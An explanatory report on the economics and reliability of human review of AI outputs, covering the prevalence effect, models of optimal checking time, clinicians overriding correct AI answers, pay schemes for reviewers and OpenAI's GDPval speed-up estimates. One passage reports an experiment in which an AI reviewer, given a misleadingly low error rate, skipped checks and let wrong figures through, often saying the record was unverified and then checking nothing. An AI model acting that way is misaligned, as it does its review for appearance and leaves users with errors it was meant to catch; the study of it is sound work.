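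### Conflicting results among radiologists

Some experiments with radiologists found no loss of skill. Evans and colleagues describe a laboratory study by David Gur and his colleagues in which prevalence made no difference to how well readers could tell abnormal cases from normal ones across all possible thresholds. A reanalysis, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), found that the confidence ratings of 14 readers did change with prevalence, as one would expect if readers had moved their threshold but were as skilled as before.

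Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, showed the same 30 chest images to three groups of experienced radiologists, 22 in all, and gave the groups different expectations about how many were abnormal. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports that they found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' skill. But half of the images were abnormal, so none of the radiologists spent hours looking at normal ones. The study therefore tested the effect of being told that abnormalities are rare, while Evans and colleagues tested something closer to the effect of seeing few of them.

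It is unclear how much the prevalence effect applies to reading text. A lawyer who looks up every citation will find an invented case even if it is the first in a year. The effect is more likely to matter for errors that a reviewer has to notice while reading, such as a wrong figure in a familiar table or an implausible dose.

### Making errors less rare

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms.

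Bursts seem to help professionals as well. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave screeners five sets of X-rayed bags. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that only the fourth set contained many weapons, and that screeners got better at finding them in that set and stayed better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

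An employer could do something similar by planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with letters instead of documents. Planting known targets and giving feedback reduced the effect, but when people had to look for two letters, they improved most on whichever one the researchers planted more often. A law firm that plants only invented cases may therefore do little to help its lawyers notice misquotations.

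Adding more reviewers does not always reduce misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is right 49% of the time, a majority of three is right about 48% of the time, and larger groups are right even less often. Majority votes reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common, because most students then classified them correctly.

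Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous. To give the workers feedback, the researchers mixed in cells with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. Workers in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells, and a larger share of their mistakes were false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, partly because the researchers could then correct for the workers' tendency to rate rare positives too low. A firm could ask reviewers how likely each output is to be wrong and use planted errors to adjust their answers.

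*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting known targets in simulated screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### How long a check is worth continuing

Lijo gives a reason for the catch rate to fall that has nothing to do with perception. In his model, a reviewer looks for an error for V minutes and then stops. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error if there is one. The chance that she finds it is

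c = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. She finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

Suppose that an error takes R minutes to repair, and that an escaped error costs L minutes of somebody's time later. Finding an error then saves L − R minutes. At the start of the check, a minute of looking finds an error with a probability of about p/κ, so it saves about p(L − R)/κ minutes on average. If that is less than one minute, she should not start. Checking therefore pays only when the AI's error rate is above

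p† = κ / (L − R)

Above p†, she should continue until another minute of looking would save only a minute. The best checking time is

V = κ ln(p / p†)

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and L at 600, or ten hours. This gives a p† of 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
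| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5.0 |

The reviewer's catch rate in this table falls from 92% to 15% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, even though she is neither lazy nor biased. She always stops checking when the chance that an undiscovered error remains has fallen to p†, so the number of escaped errors stays the same. Until the AI's error rate falls below p†, a better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach the client. Below p†, she doesn't check at all, and any further improvement in the AI does reduce that number.

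A firm could require her to keep checking each output for 8.9 minutes however good the AI became. At an error rate of 1%, she would miss only 1.7 errors per 1,000 outputs. But the extra eight minutes per output would save only about four minutes by preventing errors, so the firm would lose time overall.

Making outputs easier to check is a better way to reduce escaped errors. If links to the sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, p† would fall to 0.42% and half as many errors would escape. At an AI error rate of 5%, the best checking time would fall from 8.9 to 6.2 minutes.

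The exact results rest on the simplifying assumptions that each draft contains at most one important error, repairs always work, and the reviewer never changes anything that was right. If the chance of finding an error rises differently with time, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate. If the reviewer stops looking as soon as she finds one error, slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. Errors remain in 0.84% of outputs at an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.60% at 30%.

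### Trusting the AI too much

The reviewer in the model knows the AI's error rate, which real reviewers often do not. Most physicians in the heart-sound study, for instance, did not mention unprompted that their AI had deteriorated. Suppose the AI errs 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it errs 1% of the time. She checks each output for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, which saves more than 11 minutes, but she catches only 15% of errors instead of 92%. The additional missed errors lose the firm 45 minutes per output, for a net loss of about 33 minutes.

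Trusting the AI too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. If she overestimated the error rate tenfold, she would spend about seven minutes more than necessary checking each output. With stakes like these, a reviewer who is unsure of the AI's error rate should assume it is higher than it appears.

People sometimes trust automation too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people relied on a system more as it became more reliable, but less than its reliability justified. Some reviewers may therefore keep checking after it stops being worthwhile, and catch more errors than the model predicts.

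Lijo tested the model on the AI reviewer described earlier, which had nine figures to check in each company brief. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it the error rate was higher, as the model predicts. But it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews, whereas the model predicts gradual changes. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. It checked every figure in just over half of reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% or more. No errors escaped at 10% or more because nine lookups covered the whole brief, so the test did not reproduce the constant number of escaped errors in the table above.

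In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when Lijo told it the true rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. That saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors only because it didn't look up those lines. Telling it to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the record as unverified and then checked nothing.

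As Lijo acknowledges, this is not direct evidence about human reviewers. The AI reviewer followed a cost calculation in its instructions, and a lawyer is unlikely to read a brief that way.

The closest human evidence comes from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés. Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to follow its recommendation automatically, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. In Lijo's model, by contrast, a better AI never lowers the final accuracy of a reviewer who knows the error rate. The recruiters' lower accuracy is what one would expect if they relaxed too much.

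The recruiters saw the recommendations while they were deciding, so the experiment did not measure how often reviewers catch errors in finished work. A working paper is also weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed article. One experiment on hiring can't establish that better AI generally makes professionals less accurate.

### Paying reviewers to keep looking

In Lijo's example, an escaped error wastes ten hours, but they may not be the reviewer's hours. If she loses only an hour to embarrassment and rework, it is in her own interest to stop checking once the AI's error rate falls below 5/50, or 10%, although her employer would want her to continue until it falls to 0.85%. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict in a more general model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They conclude that better AI can lower the quality of some people's work even if everyone is rational,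 because workers who are poor at checking delegate too much.

An employer can try to close the gap with pay, but Gérard Cachon and Hamsa Bastani argue that this becomes harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in an article partly generated by AI, says that firms may respond by delaying better AI, accepting its occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

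In the running example, a check takes $10 of the reviewer's time and catches 60% of errors. Suppose her employer pays her for each output that turns out to be correct, and ignore the correct outputs that she spoils. If the AI errs 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct output by six percentage points, so the payment must be at least $167 to make checking worth her time. If the AI errs 1% of the time, checking adds only 0.6 points, so the payment must be at least $1,667. No firm would pay that for nearly every output, most of which would be correct without checking, to prevent a few errors that cost $1,000 each.

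A bonus for each error she catches would also have to rise from $167 to $1,667. The employer would pay it only six times per 1,000 outputs, so the average cost would stay at $10 per output. But she would have to check about 167 outputs for every bonus, and a reviewer who dislikes uncertain income would want more than $10 per output on average. Someone would also have to confirm that each correction was right.

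Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that when pay is based on accuracy, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort rises without limit as the error rate, p, approaches zero. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the average payment grows at least as fast as 1/p. Other rules, such as a prize for a perfect batch, might slow the growth but not stop it.

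Their proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A large fine for each escaped error could give the same incentive at little average cost to the employer, provided people would still accept the job. Courts already do something similar when they sanction lawyers for invented citations. But a fixed fine becomes less effective as errors become rarer, because a lawyer who skips a check is less likely to incur it.

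Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for finding seeded errors instead. Suppose the employer plants an error in 5% of the outputs and pays $333 for each one the reviewer corrects. If she catches 60% of them, she earns an average of $10 per output, which covers her time. Her earnings from these bonuses don't depend on the AI's own error rate, so the bonus can stay the same as the AI improves. The scheme works only if she can't tell the seeded errors from the AI's own, so that she has to check every output to find them.

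Convincing seeded errors may be hard to make. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes look natural, but they may come from an older model whose errors were easier to spot. If all the seeded errors are of one kind, a rational reviewer will look only for that kind.

The scheme also doesn't discourage false overrides, which the model leaves out. A reviewer who earns $333 for each seeded error she catches and loses nothing for a needless change has a reason to change anything that looks doubtful. The employer could deduct pay for each correct output she spoils, but would first have to find those outputs. The bonus can't make unprofitable review profitable either. In the running example, review loses money when the AI errs 1% of the time, and the employer would keep losing money by paying the reviewer to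 keep checking.

### How a lower catch rate changes the break-even rate

A fall in the catch rate matters most if the false override rate and the cost per review don't fall too. The table shows the effect of halving some of the quantities in the running example (a 60% catch rate, 2% false overrides and $10 per review).

| What halves | Break-even error rate | Net value per output at a 10% error rate |
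|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | $32 |
| Catch rate only | 9.4% | $2 |
| Catch rate and false override rate | 6.5% | $11 |
| Catch rate and review cost | 7.8% | $7 |
| All three | 4.8% | $16 |

If reviewers miss more errors but take just as long and spoil just as many correct outputs, the break-even rate nearly doubles. This could happen when a reviewer's mind wanders as she reads. If she instead demands stronger evidence before changing anything, she should also spoil fewer correct outputs. If she skips half of her checks, she catches half as many errors, spends half as much time and spoils half as many correct outputs. The break-even rate then stays the same because each remaining check is as good as before, but the firm gets only half the benefit.

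Less careful review is a saving only if the doctor uses the time for something else. If she still spends the same ten minutes on a note, she saves nothing.

In the experiments with patient messages and mammograms, more than a fifth of the items were wrong. If the prevalence effect applies, the same professionals would catch a smaller share of the errors made by an AI that is wrong once in 100 outputs. An employer should therefore measure the catch rate at an error rate close to the one its reviewers face. Measuring it at a 1% error rate would be slow, because a test with 100 errors would need 10,000 outputs.

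## How often do reviewers overturn correct output?

In three medical experiments, doctors gave a wrong final answer in about 5% to 19% of the cases where the answer they were checking or consulting was right. The 5% comes from the mammography experiment. The higher figures come from doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so they probably overstate how often someone reviewing finished work would change a right answer to a wrong one. But if the AI is very accurate, even a 5% rate would add more errors than review removes.

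### The effect of a more accurate AI

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, so the false override rate has to fall too. Review raises accuracy only if that rate is below pc / (1 − p). With a catch rate of 60%, that limit falls slightly faster than the AI's error rate:

| AI error rate | Correct outputs per 1,000 | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Highest false override rate at which accuracy doesn't fall |
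|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 990 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

At an AI error rate of 1%, review adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer overturns more than one correct output in 165. In the running example, she overturns one in 50. Each time the AI's error rate fell by a factor of ten, reviewers would have to overturn about a tenth as many correct outputs for review to break even.

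### Diagnosing ear disease

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images of eardrums. For the main diagnosis, they chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a different order, with an AI's answer beside each one. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

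Clinicians made 1,300 assessments. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. When they diagnosed these cases again, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 and rejected it in 104. Only 33 of the 104 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis.

Because there were three possible answers, the clinician and the AI could both be wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 71 rejections were like this, but its other counts imply between two and seven. That leaves 64 to 69 false overrides, in which the clinician rejected a correct answer, or nearly two thirds of the 104 rejections.

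In another 33 assessments, the clinician had agreed with the AI's correct answer the first time but gave a wrong one the second time, even though the correct answer was in view. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency over three months. That is plausible, but the patient would still have received the wrong diagnosis. With these included, clinicians were wrong in about 8% of the 1,235 assessments where the AI was right, and right in 33 to 38 of the 65 where the AI was wrong. Override precision was only about 26%, close to the 24% for physicians' edits to AI-written consultation notes.

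| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 26 (34%) | 30 (16%) | 48 (20%) |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 (42%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (17%) |
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

All three groups did much better with the AI than without it. The professors were the most accurate on their own but less accurate than the senior residents when both had the AI, partly because the professors rejected its answer about twice as often. Every group was wrong in more than half of its rejections.

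These clinicians were revising their own first diagnosis and took a median of three seconds per image. The researchers left out completely healthy ears and any image on which two specialists disagreed, so the 8% may not apply to ordinary practice.

### Barrett's oesophagus

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists who looked for cancerous or precancerous tissue in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Pathologists had confirmed the right answers from tissue samples. In one arm, the doctors judged each video alone and then again with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

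Roser and colleagues report that doctors disregarded correct AI guidance and reached a wrong diagnosis in about 16% of 1,034 decisions. That total includes decisions where the AI was wrong. In the 880 decisions where the AI was right, the doctors' final answer was wrong 165 times, or 19%.

In 154 of the 165, the doctor had been wrong before seeing the AI's answer and didn't change her mind. In the other 11, the doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right. Most of the 19% therefore reflects doctors' reluctance to give up their own answers. In a review, the AI's answer stands unless the reviewer changes it, so a similar reluctance to make changes could protect the AI's correct answers. That protection would be weaker if the reviewer always worked out her own answer first.

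When the AI was wrong, the doctors reached the right answer in only 55 of 154 decisions, or 36%.

The four experts did no better than the other 18 doctors. Both groups' final answers were wrong in 19% of the decisions where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the experts were right 33% of the time and the non-experts 37%. In interviews, doctors often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, except that it "did not feel right". An employer could reasonably ask for a more specific reason before a reviewer changes an output.

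### Weighing the AI's evidence

Doctors often overrule an AI even when they know it is accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how doctors combine an AI's evidence with their own. This is the radiologist study that Moehring described in the Wharton discussion.

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI's predictions used only the X-ray. For each possible disease, radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average judgement of five specialists in chest radiology.

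The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists but, as Moehring said, didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, which helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced radiologists' errors by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model based on odds. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The AI's evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if she didn't. The best-fitting model was approximately

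log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

A person who correctly combined her own evidence with the AI's would give each a weight of 1, and her likelihood ratio for the AI's evidence would count only what it added to her own. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

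Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI predicts disease, a prediction nine times as likely when disease is present as when it is absent. If the AI has found something she missed, the right estimate is 50%, but these weights take her only to about 20%. If the AI was reacting to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and she should stay at 10%, but she would still go to about 20%.

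In the model, giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its value, but treating shared evidence as independent can make a radiologist worse than she would be without the AI. The second mistake would have moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the real radiologists did become less accurate when they saw the AI's predictions.

The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's work and a summary of its accuracy, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it inaccurate, so distrust of the AI is not an obvious explanation. A reviewer may accept that an AI is good in general and still prefer her own reading of a particular scan.

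The AI dates from 2019, but the results suggest that an override is stronger evidence of an AI error when the reviewer has information the AI lacked, such as a patient's history or a client's instructions, than when she has only interpreted the same image differently. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring has suggested that a slightly less accurate AI might work better with people if it used information they don't already have.

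### Overrides in hiring, lending and the courts

Managers who overrule a hiring test seem to have a similar problem. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could consider the rating or ignore it. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

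The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Staying in the job matters here because the median worker lasted only 99 days and spent several weeks of that in paid training. At the firms that also recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

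Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. The data don't include job offers, however, so a manager whose green applicants all declined her offers would appear to have overruled the test. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with those who made few, so it can't show what share of exceptions were mistakes. Some were probably good decisions.

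Overrides are harder to check in lending and in court. If a loan officer refuses an applicant whom a risk score had approved, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If a judge detains a defendant whom a score rated as safe to release, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which an algorithm outperformed judges at deciding which defendants to detain before trial, but that comparison doesn't show how often judges are right when they overrule an algorithm.

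### Who overrides well

Seniority is a poor guide to who should be able to overrule an AI. The ear professors and the Barrett's experts were not better at overruling it than all their junior colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues cite a further analysis of their data that found neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from it. On average, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

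A 2026 study by Daniel Martin found that radiologists gained more from AI if they judged their own accuracy well. This makes sense because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can defer to the AI in those cases and hold firm in others. An employer could test reviewers for this skill by asking how sure they are of each change and comparing their confidence with how often the changes were correct.

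### Fear of blame

A reviewer may also overrule an AI, or defer to it, to avoid blame. Suppose both kinds of mistake harm the patient equally, but a doctor expects three times as much blame for replacing a correct AI answer as for approving a wrong one. By the rule M / (L + M), she protects herself best by overruling the AI only when she is at least 75% sure that her change is right, although a 50% threshold would be best for the patient. If she instead expected three times as much blame for approving a wrong answer, her threshold would fall to 25%.

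A study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 examined how people assign this blame. Mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case involving a radiologist and an AI. Their view of the radiologist's liability depended on how she had fitted the AI into her work, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, involved 282 participants. In an earlier experiment, telling mock jurors the AI's error rate seemed to reduce the blame they placed on the radiologist.

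Reading the scan twice appeared to protect the radiologist legally, but AJMC (2026) notes that it may not when the AI has missed the abnormality. Hypothetical verdicts may also not predict real ones, and the study did not test whether fear of a lawsuit changes what radiologists decide. If a hospital required two readings for legal protection, they would certainly take more of its radiologists' time, whether or not they made diagnoses more accurate.

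Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability could explain their results. A radiologist who worried about missing a disease might let the AI raise her estimate of its probability but never lower it. They rejected this explanation because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. But the radiologists were reading the cases of past patients, whose care did not depend on the answers, so fear of blame could be stronger in a clinic.

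### A second reviewer for disagreements

An employer can reduce false overrides by sending every proposed change to a second reviewer, or arbiter, who chooses between the AI's answer and the first reviewer's. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time and the first reviewer catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. The arbiter is right in 90% of disagreements, whichever side is correct. For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

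| | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
| First reviewer only | 60 | 198 | 97.62% |
| First reviewer and arbiter | 54 | 20 | 99.34% |

The first reviewer alone lowers accuracy by 1.38 percentage points, but review with the arbiter raises it by 0.34 points. The arbiter blocks 178 bad corrections and six good ones. She reviews only 258 of the 10,000 outputs, so she adds little to the cost.

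Review can still lose money. In the running example, where any wrong output costs $1,000, the accuracy gain is worth $3.42 per output, but the first reviewer's time costs $10. If the arbiter's time also costs $10 per case, review pays for itself only when a wrong output costs at least $3,000.

The assumption that the arbiter is right 90% of the time is demanding, because people tend to disagree about hard cases. In this example, the AI is right in 198 of the 258 disagreements, or 77%. An arbiter who is right less often than that lowers accuracy, and the employer would do better to reject every change without looking at it. If the AI erred only once in 1,000 outputs, it would be right in 97% of disagreements, and the arbiter would have to be right more often than that to improve accuracy.

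The arbiter must also judge independently of the first reviewer. Suppose she still approves 90% of good corrections but, because she shares the first reviewer's habits, also approves half of the bad ones. Review would then correct 54 outputs and spoil 99. An employer could get more independent judgments by hiding which answer came from the AI and by choosing an arbiter who does not work for the first reviewer or have any other reason to defer to the first reviewer.

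## How much of the time AI saves does review use up?

The remaining term in the net value formula is the review cost, k. In OpenAI's calculations for GPT-5, reviewing the model's work would use up about 70% of the time that its successful outputs saved. That share falls as the AI gets better, but with the same tasks and review times it can't go below about 27%, because an expert still has to read every output.

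### OpenAI's calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Experienced professionals based each task on their own work and supplied a finished version. Other experts in the same occupation compared that version with the AI's without being told which was which.

For 220 of the tasks, the researchers also estimated how much time the AI could save. Professionals said that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task, and GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to do one. The researchers imagined an expert who gives the AI a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. Her average time per task is

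g + k + (1 − a)H

where g is the time the AI takes, k is the review time, a is the share of outputs that pass, and H is the time the task takes by hand. The researchers counted an output as passing if graders preferred it to the professional's version, which they did for 39% of GPT-5's outputs. The expert would therefore spend 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, instead of 404. That makes her 1.12 times as fast.

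She could also ask the AI to try again whenever an output fails. At a 39% pass rate, she would need 2.6 attempts on average and have to review each one. This would take about 291 minutes, for a speed-up of 1.39.

| Model | Outputs that pass | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review, one attempt | Speed-up with review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
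| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four at producing outputs, but the expert would have been slower using it than working alone. With these review times, an AI saves time only if more than about 28% of its outputs pass.

The figure for repeated attempts could be too high or too low. It uses the same pass rate for every task, although an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve her instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

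OpenAI announced these tests in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes the company as saying leading models can do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". OpenAI added that these figures counted only the models' running time and fees, not human oversight. For GPT-5, including review and rework reduces the speed-up from 90 times to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

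### Usable failures and cheap repairs

The calculation understates the time AI saves, because an output can be worse than an experienced professional's and still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only the outputs rated that low, about 18% of the total, she would be 2.2 times as fast as by hand.

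She would also rarely have to start over. Lijo recalculated the result for GPT-5 without assuming how long it takes to fix a failed output. The speed-up is 1.12 if every failure needs a complete redo and 3.56 if fixing a failure takes no time. The true figure for this workflow should lie between the two, and OpenAI's estimate for a single attempt is at the bottom of that range.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) provides some evidence on repair times in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed 15 AI-written code changes by hand. None was ready to use, and the reviewers estimated that each would take an average of 42 minutes to fix. This estimate covers a small number of programming tasks, so it can't be applied to a legal brief or a financial model.

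The review time of 109 minutes is also uncertain. The graders were comparing several versions of the same work, which may take longer than checking one. But they were not responsible for the result, and a lawyer who signs a brief may well read it more carefully. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing work done by people. If a supervisor would have spent 109 minutes checking the professional's own version, the maximum speed-up rises from about 3.6 to 4.5.

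### Newer results

Pass rates have risen since these tests, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a new review time. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give the same 109 minutes and the same speed-ups for the same four models. On their poster, they report that the best model now matches or beats the professionals about 74% of the time, but they give no new review time.

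According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the model matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast. That speed again covers only producing outputs. If the tasks still took 404 minutes by hand and 109 to review, and every tie counted as a pass, an expert who waited for the model would be about 1.5 times as fast as by hand, or about 1.8 times as fast if she did other work while it ran.

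More recent measurements also cover the AI's part of the work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. Fewer turns don't necessarily make the finished work quicker to check.

### The ceiling

Suppose that a task takes 400 minutes by hand and 110 minutes to review, that the AI's own time is negligible, and that the expert redoes every output that fails.

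| Outputs that pass | Average time per task | Speed-up | Share of the saving used up by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 350 minutes | 1.14 | 69% |
| 70% | 230 minutes | 1.74 | 39% |
| 90% | 150 minutes | 2.67 | 31% |
| 99% | 114 minutes | 3.51 | 28% |
| 100% | 110 minutes | 3.64 | 28% |

Even a perfect AI makes the expert only 3.6 times as fast if she reviews everything it produces, because her speedup can't exceed the time the work takes by hand divided by the time it takes to review.

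Halving the review time would save 55 minutes per task at either a 40% or a 90% pass rate. Halving the number of failures would save 120 minutes per task at 40%, but only 20 at 90%. A firm whose AI is already accurate therefore has more to gain from output that is easier to check than from a more accurate model.

These speed-ups compare AI plus review with doing the work by hand, so they can't show whether the review itself is worthwhile. In the bottom row, the firm works 3.6 times as fast as before, but it spends all 110 minutes checking outputs that were right. It could have skipped the checks and lost nothing, but it didn't know that in advance.

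### Saved time and escaped errors

The easiest way to save time on review is to do less of it. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in six, but leaves both errors in. She saves time compared with the first analyst only if correcting them later takes less than 28 minutes in total.

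To make this comparison in general, Lijo divides the time a tool saves per task by the number of additional errors per task that reach the user. He calls the result the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = time saved per task / additional escaped errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks has a break-even defect cost of 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes, so it is worth using only if an escaped error costs less than ten hours of work on average. An employer needs a rough estimate of what errors cost to apply this, but it's often enough to know whether the figure is closer to one hour or a hundred.

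Lijo applied this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added about 25 wrong answers per 100, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, and few mistakes in client work do so little harm. The consultants used the AI while working on the task, so the result doesn't measure review of finished outputs.

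OpenAI's calculation doesn't include a rate of missed errors, because it assumes that the expert recognises every bad output. With GPT-5 and one attempt, she saves 44 minutes per task. If she missed one more error in every ten tasks than when working by hand, the saving would be wiped out if that error lost more than 440 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 outputs that lost to human work as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its outputs.

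The same division shows how much loss review must prevent to be worth its time. Suppose a reviewer spends 110 minutes on each output, catches 60% of errors and never makes a correct output wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she catches six errors per 100 outputs, so review is worthwhile if catching an error saves the equivalent of more than about 31 hours of work. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the figure is about 306 hours. She could shorten her checks as the AI improves, as in Lijo's model of optimal checking time, but she would then catch a smaller share of the errors.

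### Will checking stay expensive?

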